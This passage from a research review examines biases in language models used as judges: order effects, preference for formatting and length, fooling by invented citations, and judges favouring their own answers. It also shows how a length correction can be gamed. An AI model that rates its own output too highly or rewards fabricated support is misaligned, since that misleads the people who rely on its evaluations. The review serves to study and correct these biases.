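3. If they differ, PORTIA searches for better places to cut. It tries every combination and keeps the one where the paired pieces have the most words in common. The judge then compares the new pieces in both orders, and PORTIA returns a verdict only if the two results match.

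In the third step, the similarity of each pair of pieces is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the piece with more. An answer with ten possible cuts can be divided into three pieces in 45 ways, so two such answers give 45 × 45 = 2,025 combinations. A program can check them quickly without calling the judge. PORTIA keeps all the text in its original order and leaves very short answers whole. The two-sentence answer about bread has only one place to cut, so it would go to the judge unsplit.

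Li, Wang and colleagues tested six judges on 1,920 comparisons each, with three prompt formats. When GPT-4 scored both answers, its verdicts matched across the two orders in 92.8% of cases without PORTIA and 98.0% with it. When Claude 2 had to name the better answer, PORTIA raised its consistency from 28.3% to 83.3%. PORTIA barely helped an early Qwen model that had to place its preference on a scale between the two answers. The model favoured the second answer more than 90% of the time with or without PORTIA, so its consistency rose only from 8.1% to 9.4%.

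Some of the improvement may come from the second attempt. A judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would agree with itself half the time on the first attempt, but three-quarters of the time if it could try again after each disagreement. Agreement with people is better evidence. On 80 close pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of five human experts 60% of the time without PORTIA and 65% with it, while GPT-3.5 improved from 55% to 64%. Those gains amount to only four questions for GPT-4 and seven for GPT-3.5. Code accounted for 17% of PORTIA's failures, more than any other category, which makes sense because code is harder than an essay to assess in parts.

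### Correcting the probabilities

Swapping two answers usually changes their labels as well as their order. If the prompt calls the first answer "A" and the second "B", an answer that moves to second place becomes "B", and the judge may favour the letter A itself. Zheng and colleagues found that an early version of Claude favoured "Assistant A" for its name. Li, Chen and colleagues developed CalibraEval, which corrects for position and label together. It requires no human-labelled data, but it does require the probability that the judge assigns to each letter.

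For each pair of answers, the judge sees three versions of the prompt, and CalibraEval records the probability of the verdict "A" in each:

- s₀: A is answer 1 and comes first.
- s₁: A is still answer 1, but it comes second.
- s₂: A is now answer 2 and comes first.

An unbiased judge would give A the same probability in the first two versions, because A stands for the same answer. In the third version A stands for the other answer, so s₀ and s₂ should add up to 1. Real judges break both rules. CalibraEval looks for a function g that turns the observed probabilities into corrected ones that follow the rules as closely as possible. It does this by minimising the following sum over all the pairs:

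L = Σ { [g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]² }

The first two terms penalise violations of the two rules. Without the third term, g could satisfy both by turning every probability into 0.5, which would make the judge useless. The third term prevents this by rewarding corrected probabilities that differ between the two answers, and λ sets the size of that reward.

Suppose a judge gives the label "A" a probability of 0.70 when A is answer 1 and 0.60 when A is answer 2. It picks A both times, so its two verdicts contradict each other, but it favors A slightly more when A is answer 1. If g turns 0.70 into 0.55 and 0.60 into 0.45, the corrected probabilities add up to 1 and answer 1 wins both times. For this judge, a probability of about 0.65 for "A" means that it favors neither answer.

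CalibraEval also requires g to preserve order, so a higher observed probability can never become a lower corrected one. To ensure this, it sorts all the observed probabilities and builds g as a staircase:

g(zₖ) = (e^d₀ + … + e^dₖ) / (e^d₀ + … + e^d_M)

The z values are the sorted probabilities, with 0 and 1 added at the ends, and M is the position of the last z value. Each d controls the height of one step. Because e^d is always positive, the staircase can only go up. An optimisation procedure adjusts the d values to reduce L, and a final stage fills in g between the observed points.

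The method improved average consistency for all six judges, but the strongest had little room to improve. Kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.39 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.781 to 0.785 for GPT-4o. ChatGPT's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. The method can easily correct an average shift towards one letter, but a preference that changes from question to question is much harder to correct because g makes the same correction wherever the judge reports the same probability. Many commercial models also don't provide the probabilities that CalibraEval needs.

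### How large is the bias now?

Few people today would choose the judges used in these early experiments. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 more recent judges in March and April 2026, using human comparisons from MT-Bench. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half, in either direction, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

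Thirteen of the 21 judges scored 0.05 or less, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004. The worst was Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, at 0.192. A judge's price or family does not reliably predict its bias. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini 0.013, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Norman and colleagues also counted how often individual verdicts changed with the order of the answers. They cite earlier studies in which this happened in 25% to 50% of cases. Among the 16 judges they tested this way, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench but 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench. This fits the earlier finding about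 close answers, if "close" means close in the judge's view. Two solutions to a maths problem look equally good to a model that can't solve it, so their order has more influence.

Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study (0.992) but also the strongest position bias. It made the same mistakes each time. For all these results, the researchers turned off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models, which may behave differently with reasoning on.

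Some published estimates are lower. Soumik (2026), in a third paper titled *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias and found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five models from 2024 and 2025. But that test used 50 pairs of identical answers and let the judge declare a tie, so the right verdict was obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the five, and its score of 0.125 on real pairs would be about 0.25 on Soumik's scale if it declared few ties. Order seems to affect the verdict more when the judge has to weigh one answer's strengths against another's than when the answers are identical.

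*The Coin Flip Judge?*, which repeated each judgement many times, also points to a remaining bias. The first answer won most of the runs on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. The study is small, though, and the GPT-4.1-mini result could easily be due to chance.

*JudgeSense*, a benchmark that tests how judges react to changes in the prompt, found no evidence that judges pick the first answer, "A", by default. An early version seemed to show that most do, but it had put the correct answer first in every comparison, so a judge that always picked A looked the same as one that was always right. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark with every pair in both orders. Of the 25 judges they tested, the median picked A 51.8% of the time when choosing between search passages and 50.4% when choosing between chat answers. No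 judge picked A more than 60% of the time on either task. The lowest rate, 4.5%, came from a Claude Sonnet model that gave unreadable replies in 43% of cases. The new results don't cover any OpenAI models, and a judge that picks A half the time may still change individual verdicts with the order.

JudgeSense mainly tests another irrelevant change, the wording of the instructions. For example, a judge decides whether a statement is factually correct under one prompt and whether it is accurate under another. A judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each prompt twice and subtracted this variation from the effect of rewording. Rewording lowered agreement by a further 4.5 percentage points for chat answers and 3.4 for search passages. The drop was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, partly because a verdict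 can change in more ways on a five-point scale. The same correction would be useful in tests of order, because some of the 9% and 17% of verdicts that changed in Norman and colleagues' study would probably have changed without a swap.

### What swapping can't fix

Judging in both orders is most useful for comparing systems. Suppose System A's answers are better on 60% of questions, and the judge picks the better answer except on a random 20% of questions, where it picks whichever answer comes first. If A always comes first, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68% of the comparisons. If it always comes second, it wins 48% and appears to be the worse system. With both orders, A wins 58%, which is slightly below the true 60% but still puts A ahead. Choosing the order at random for each question gives the same result on average with half as many judgments, but with more noise.

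For a single pair of answers, judging both orders makes the verdict consistent but doesn't make the judge better at identifying the correct answer. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each with one correct answer, and gives the same verdict in both orders for 80 of them, 68 right and 12 wrong. On the other 20, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Judging each pair once, in a random order, gets about half of those 20 right, for a total of about 78. Judging both orders gives 68 correct verdicts, 12 wrong ones and 20 ties. If a coin toss settles the ties, the expected total is again 78.

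The effect of swapping on measured accuracy therefore depends on how the test treats ties. On MT-Bench, where people can also declare a tie, Soumik found that swapping raised all five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs where one answer is always better, swapping lowered agreement for all five by 1.5 to 11.1 points, with the largest drop for GPT-4o, from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie is never correct on LLMBar, so every correct verdict that became a tie counted as a new error.

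Averaging scores can work better than combining verdicts, because scores also show how strongly the judge prefers an answer. In the bread example with one extra point for the first answer, the averages recovered the judge's preference for A. That preference was correct, but averaging would also have recovered a wrong one. If the judge scores B a point higher in both orders because B has a heading and bullet points, B wins with a conflict rate of zero, even though its explanation of why bread goes stale is wrong.

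## Do judges reward length and formatting, and can better instructions stop them?

To test whether a judge rewards headings or extra words, a researcher has to change them while keeping the content the same. Soumik, who found little position bias in five judges, built pairs of answers that do this for the same study. He used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write them for 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. In the style pairs, both answers have the same content, but one is in plain prose and the other uses markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. In the length pairs, one answer elaborates on the other without adding facts. The short answers average 64 words and the long ones 178.

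A fair judge would call all of these pairs ties. Soumik's bias score measures how far a judge leans to one side:

b = P(prefers the target) − P(prefers the other answer)

The target is the markdown answer or the longer answer, and the score runs from −1 to 1. A judge that picks markdown in 80% of pairs, prose in 10% and a tie in 10% has a style bias of 0.70. The judges saw every style pair in both orders.

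| Judge | Style bias | Verbosity bias | Preferred a complete answer to a truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a fault. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the style pairs and chose the answer they would rather use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama favored markdown more strongly than its 73% suggests, because it called most of the remaining pairs ties and chose prose only 3% of the time.

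This check is very small, and one of the two readers ran the study. The readers agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. But the margin of error on the human rate is about 13 percentage points, and even a human rate of 70% would be lower than the rate for four of the five judges.

### Padding or completeness?

The verbosity scores differ much more between judges. Llama and the two Gemini models clearly preferred the longer answer. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance.

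One of the main claims in Soumik's paper is that every judge preferred the shorter answer, but its tables show that three of the five preferred the longer one. The claim is probably left over from an earlier version, which scored these verdicts by position in the prompt. In 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter, so position did not reliably indicate length. The tables are the safer source because they use the actual lengths.

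A judge might also prefer long answers because they usually contain more. To test this, Soumik added 25 pairs, each matching a full answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to about 182. The longer answer is better in these pairs, and all five judges usually chose it. This is useful evidence about Claude and GPT-4o, which gave no credit for padding but did reward completeness. It is weaker evidence about the Gemini models and Llama, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on this test.

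### What rubrics and reasoning achieve

Soumik then compared a plain prompt with eight other strategies: a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, judging in both orders, a majority vote over three runs of the same judge, a panel of different models, a reference answer, and two combinations. The table below shows agreement with people on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench for the plain prompt and the four other strategies covered by the significance tests. The cheaper combination puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders.

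| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning first | Both orders | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Calls per verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

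Claude's agreement rose the most, by 11.5 percentage points, from the lowest starting level. With the plain prompt, Claude declared 98 ties, about the same number as people did, but apparently on the wrong pairs, since its agreement rose when reasoning cut its ties to 14. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, and with the combination it cost about $0.001 per verdict, compared with $0.015 for Claude. Nothing made a clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

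Twenty comparisons will produce about one "significant" result by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so Soumik applied a stricter threshold. The paper says in some places that three gains survive this correction and in others that two do. Its tables suggest that the count depends on which of its two statistical tests is used. The combination's gains for Claude and Flash survive under both tests. Claude's gain from reasoning alone survives under one test, with a p-value of 0.0009, but not under the other, where it is 0.004 and the threshold at that point in the procedure is about 0.003.

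Instructions that improved agreement with people did not always reduce bias. Reasoning alone reduced Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But the combination, which improved Claude's agreement most, raised its style bias to 0.73. The combination also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, including GPT-4o (from −0.04 to +0.28), Claude (from −0.12 to +0.14) and Llama (from +0.44 to +0.56). The rubric may be partly responsible, because two of its five criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning, and a longer answer can look better on both.

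### Polished answers to the wrong question

In most test sets, the better answer also looks better, so a judge that notices only polish can still do well. LLMBar, the set of tricky pairs on which judging in both orders lowered agreement, removes that shortcut. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. A hundred come from existing datasets, and in the other 319 the wrong answer usually looks better.

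In the largest group of these adversarial pairs, one answer responds to the wrong instruction. Suppose the instruction is "Explain why bread goes stale faster in the fridge". A program searches for a similar instruction, such as "Explain how to keep bread fresh". A weak model answers the original, and a stronger writer, usually a better model, answers the similar one. The second answer is a well-organised guide to storing bread that never explains why it goes stale faster in the fridge. For other pairs, GPT-4 invented the similar instruction or directly wrote an attractive but unhelpful answer.

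Zeng and colleagues then had ChatGPT judge each candidate pair eight times, using four prompts and both orders, and discarded the pairs it usually got right. They checked and edited the rest by hand. When experts who hadn't built the set judged 80 of the pairs, they agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 63% on MT-Bench. A judge's errors on LLMBar are therefore unlikely to be just differences of taste. But because of the filtering, error rates on LLMBar don't show how often judges make such errors in ordinary use.

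With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Adding a few general rules, such as prioritizing whether the answer follows the instruction, raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 80.8%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and answer before judging, it reached 82.8%. Most of the improvement came from the rules, which require almost no extra computation.

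Asking GPT-4 to reason first on top of those rules lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Its written reasoning often focused on the polished answer's appeal and led it to the wrong verdict. Newer judges seem to use reasoning better. On Soumik's 200 LLMBar pairs, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% and Llama's from 66.5% to 70.5%, and it didn't lower accuracy for any of the five judges. The rubric, however, lowered Llama's accuracy to 58.5%.

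### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

None of Soumik's main strategies warns the judge about a particular bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on three newer judges. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. The right answer, 490, is in plain text. The wrong answer, 290, adds only the extra 90 pears to the bananas, but it has headed steps, typeset equations and a boxed result. The warning tells the judge that "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong."

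Yin and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of a named bias, and then decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer across 500 pairs for each kind of bias. In the citation pairs, the wrong answer cites invented studies or experts.

| Bias | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
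| Length | Plain | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| | Warning | 95.2% | 94.4% | 75.4% |
| | Second pass | 98.6% | 95.8% | 91.6% |
| Formatting | Plain | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| | Warning | 96.8% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| | Second pass | 98.4% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Citations | Plain | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| | Warning | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| | Second pass | 84.4% | 82.4% | 65.6% |

Warnings about length and formatting made almost no difference, even for Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve on length. The second pass helped much more. Some of that gain may come from a second chance to do the arithmetic, since the study doesn't report how often the judges got the same problems right without misleading presentation. But that can't explain all of it, because Claude's accuracy on the length pairs was 94.8% when the second-pass prompt mentioned bias in general and 98.6% when it mentioned length by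 name.

Citations were a bigger problem than length or formatting, and the warning worked better against them than the second pass did. In the second pass, the judge sometimes identified a claim as false and its source as fraudulent, but still rated its first verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found the same contrast in three other recent judges. When one of two equivalent answers contained empty padding, GPT-5.5 chose the unpadded one 99.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 92.2%. When the extra material looked like citations and evidence, they chose the longer answer 74.5%, 51.5% and 46.8% of the time, respectively, and most of the remaining verdicts were ties. The padding was probably easier to recognise than the elaboration in Soumik's pairs, so these results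 don't show that newer judges are unaffected by length.

A strict instruction can also stop a judge from noticing real differences. Zhao and colleagues prepared 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reach the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations leaves out a necessary step. Two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred the complete answer as the instructions became stricter.

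| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish in themselves | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first, and use real support only to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Declare a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

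Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties. The last row is unsurprising because its instruction practically requires a tie. The rows above it matter more because they resemble instructions that people actually use. The mildest warning had the best balance. On a separate set of pairs with only slight differences in quality, it cut GPT-5.5's choices of the weaker, cited answer from 50.5% to zero, and it lowered the scores in the table by at most three points.

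Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the presentation before judging. One call converts both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing steps, and a second call compares the records. The three judges then chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time. This method costs five to six times as much as a single call. The first call also involves some judging, because the model must identify which steps are missing.

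### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Some remedies adjust the judge's results afterwards. The best known is the length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

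They fit a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum, to the judge's verdicts:

P(m wins on x) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

Here m is the model, b is the baseline and x is the instruction. Each θ is a model's general quality. ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction and each ψ is a model's sensitivity to that difficulty.

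The regression can separate length from quality because a model's answers vary in length. If the model wins more often on the instructions where it writes more, the regression attributes those extra wins to length through φ. To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4, φ is 1, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4 + tanh(1)) = logistic(0.36), or about 59%. At equal length it would be logistic(−0.4), or about 40%, so the model looks better than the baseline only because its answers are longer.

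The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed. Its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-adjusted win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, a suggestive difference (p = 0.07). Arena voters may like long answers too, so the closer match suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than people did.

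A developer can still try to exploit the correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer is much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This trick raised the score of a set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data clearly support a large value, which reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

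The method corrects a model's total score, so it doesn't help someone who needs a fair verdict on one pair of answers. It also doesn't show why longer answers win. If a model's longer answers contain more substance, the regression removes some of the credit the model deserves.

### Subtracting polish from the score

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, try to correct individual verdicts. They estimate the superficial quality of each answer separately and subtract part of it from the judge's score:

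adjusted score = P − α × Q

P is the judge's score for the answer and Q is its superficial quality, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the size of the discount. (As printed, the paper's rescaling formula gives the highest score 0 and the lowest 1, which would make the lowest adjusted score the best.)

When the judge's probabilities are available, Q comes from a reference model. The judge in this experiment was text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and the reference was davinci-002, which had no such training. Each model scores an answer by the probabilities it assigns to the text. The reference model's scores reflect how fluent and likely the text is, but say little about how well it follows instructions, so an answer that scores high with the reference model and lower with the judge is probably polished but off the point. GPT-4's probabilities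 weren't available, so GPT-4 rated superficial quality itself in response to a second prompt.

Suppose a judge gives the correct bread answer, A, a score P of 0.6 and the polished one, B, a score of 0.8, and their superficial quality Q is 0.2 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, the adjusted score P − αQ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for A and 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 for B, so A wins. If α is too large, a good answer can lose because it is well written. For example, an excellent, well-written answer with P = 0.9 and Q = 0.9 beats a poor, plain one with P = 0.4 and Q = 0.1 by 0.45 to 0.35 when α is 0.5, but loses by 0.18 to 0.32 when α is 0.8. In the experiments, accuracy began to fall on both ordinary and adversarial pairs once α passed 0.8.

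On LLMBar's neighbouring-instruction pairs, using the reference model raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 43.3% to 72.8%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 70.0% to 71.5%. The prompt-based version was weaker, perhaps because a model biased towards polished text is also bad at measuring polish. The best of three prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy from 37.3% to 45.5% on the neighbouring-instruction pairs but lowered it from 88.0% to 83.5% on the ordinary ones. The reference-model version requires both the judge's probabilities and a suitable untrained related model, which users of most commercial models don't have.

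Developers who can train their own judge can add misleading answers to its training data. Zhou and colleagues took an open judge based on Vicuna-7B and added training pairs in which the wrong answer was a good answer to a similar instruction. They built these pairs from existing data, without any new labelling. Accuracy on the neighbouring-instruction pairs rose from 25.0% to 65.7%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 71.5% to 69.0%. But they had made the training pairs in almost the same way as Zeng and colleagues made that part of the test. On the pairs where GPT-4 wrote an attractive but unhelpful answer directly, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 39.4%, so the judge had apparently learned to spot one kind of misleading answer rather than to ignore polish.

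### When length and format are real merits

One objection to these corrections is that people like clear, thorough answers, so a judge should too. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, the French government's version of Chatbot Arena. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after allowing for which model wrote them. With length and vocabulary also in the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in bold text between two answers was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length.

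Adjusting for presentation can change a ranking drastically. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear sign that such adjustments make rankings more accurate, though the new order may look more plausible. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. Perhaps better models also format their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes part of what makes them good. Voting data can't show whether this is true, because the content of the answers changes along with their form.

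Controlled pairs like Soumik's keep the content fixed, but they still need a human comparison. On average, Soumik's judges preferred markdown most strongly for factual questions and maths, and least for creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a style bias of 1.00 in maths and 0.25 in creative writing, and Claude had 1.00 and 0.00. We would expect this pattern if the judges were responding partly to readability, since numbered steps help with a calculation more than with a story. A judge's preference counts as bias only to the extent that it exceeds that of people reading the same text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures length preference this way. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, but Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less.

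People can also be wrong, so the strongest evidence comes from questions with known answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges for image tasks, defines length bias as

LB = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

A judge that rewards length only when it reflects quality should have a length bias close to zero. A judge that chooses correctly in 90% of pairs where the longer answer is right, but in only 60% where the shorter one is, has a length bias of 30 points. If the longer answer is right in 80% of the test pairs, this judge's overall accuracy is 84%, but on a balanced set it would be 75%. The same study found an even sharper drop for a related bias, a preference for the more informative answer whether or not it is correct. The judges' accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong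 in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half.

Length can also make judging harder without making the judge prefer long answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four recent judges generally became less accurate as outputs grew longer on three of six datasets. The other three showed no such trend. A fair test of length bias therefore needs pairs of similar total length in both groups it compares, so that difficulty reading long answers isn't mistaken for a preference.

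## Do judges favour text from their own model or its relatives?

Suppose a model writes the short, correct answer about bread, and a developer then uses the same model to judge that answer against the long, wrong one. The model correctly picks its own answer. A simple count of how often judges vote for themselves would record this as self-preference, and it would make the best models look the most biased, since they have the most good answers to vote for. Self-preference is a fault only when a judge rates its own text more highly than the text deserves. To measure that, researchers need an independent assessment of the text's quality, and much of the disagreement between their studies comes from how they get one.

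### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other two models and by humans, seeing each pair in both orders. In one test it picked the better summary, and in another it picked the one it thought it had written.

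The researchers could detect a bias without human ratings. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 agreed, GPT-3.5 would give its own summary 40%, and the two figures would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair favoured its own summaries.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a retrained version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes preference, though they accept that a correlation can't prove it. Versions retrained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The link may hold however a model is trained, or something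 else, such as general confidence in choosing between two texts, may drive both recognition and preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a simpler explanation, which is that judges like text that is familiar to them. The measure of familiarity is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the judge assigns to each token. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and 20 if every token has a probability of 1/20. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. The study compared six models' verdicts with human verdicts on the same pairs of answers. The models favoured the answer with lower perplexity more than people did, whether or not one of the answers was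 their own. If this explanation is right, a judge will also favour text from a related model that writes similarly.

### Eight judges rank one another's answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of current models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names, scoring them on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranking them from first to eighth with no ties. The study covers 13,760 judgements, including those from 200 simulated consultations and some follow-up tests.

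Its main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares how different judges rank the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ rₖ − r_own, summed over the other judges k

J is the number of judges, here eight. Each rₖ is the rank another judge gives the answer, and r_own is the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the seven other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2. Writing strong answers does not raise a model's bias score, because every judge ranks the same text.

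Comparing ranks also removes differences in how strictly judges score. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. It still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so it apparently scored all answers harshly.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The table also shows how often each model's answers beat their rivals according to the model itself and according to the other judges. The other judges' win rates follow from the study's figures, because an answer ranked r beats 8 − r of its seven rivals, so each place higher adds a seventh of the possible wins.

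| Judge | Own answers' win rate, by its own ranking | The same answers' win rate, by the other judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 48% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 86% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 20% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 51% | +0.65 |
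| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14% | +0.32 |

The first column doesn't separate a judge's bias from the quality of its own answers. Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased there, but the other judges also thought that Opus wrote the best answers. Both Qwen models ranked their own weak answers higher than any other judge did, although they look only modestly biased in that column. The same problem appears within a single judge in the consultations. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations fell from first place overall after two turns to last after eight, and its own win rate fell with them, from 72.6% to 29.9%. But its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive throughout, at +0.62 after two turns and +0.41 after eight.

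Answer Rank Bias leaves the best model little room to show a bias. The other judges ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so even if Opus had ranked itself first every time, its bias would have been only about +1.0. Its measured bias was +0.97, close to that limit. We therefore can't use this measure to tell whether Opus is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had much more room to rank its own answers higher than the other judges did.

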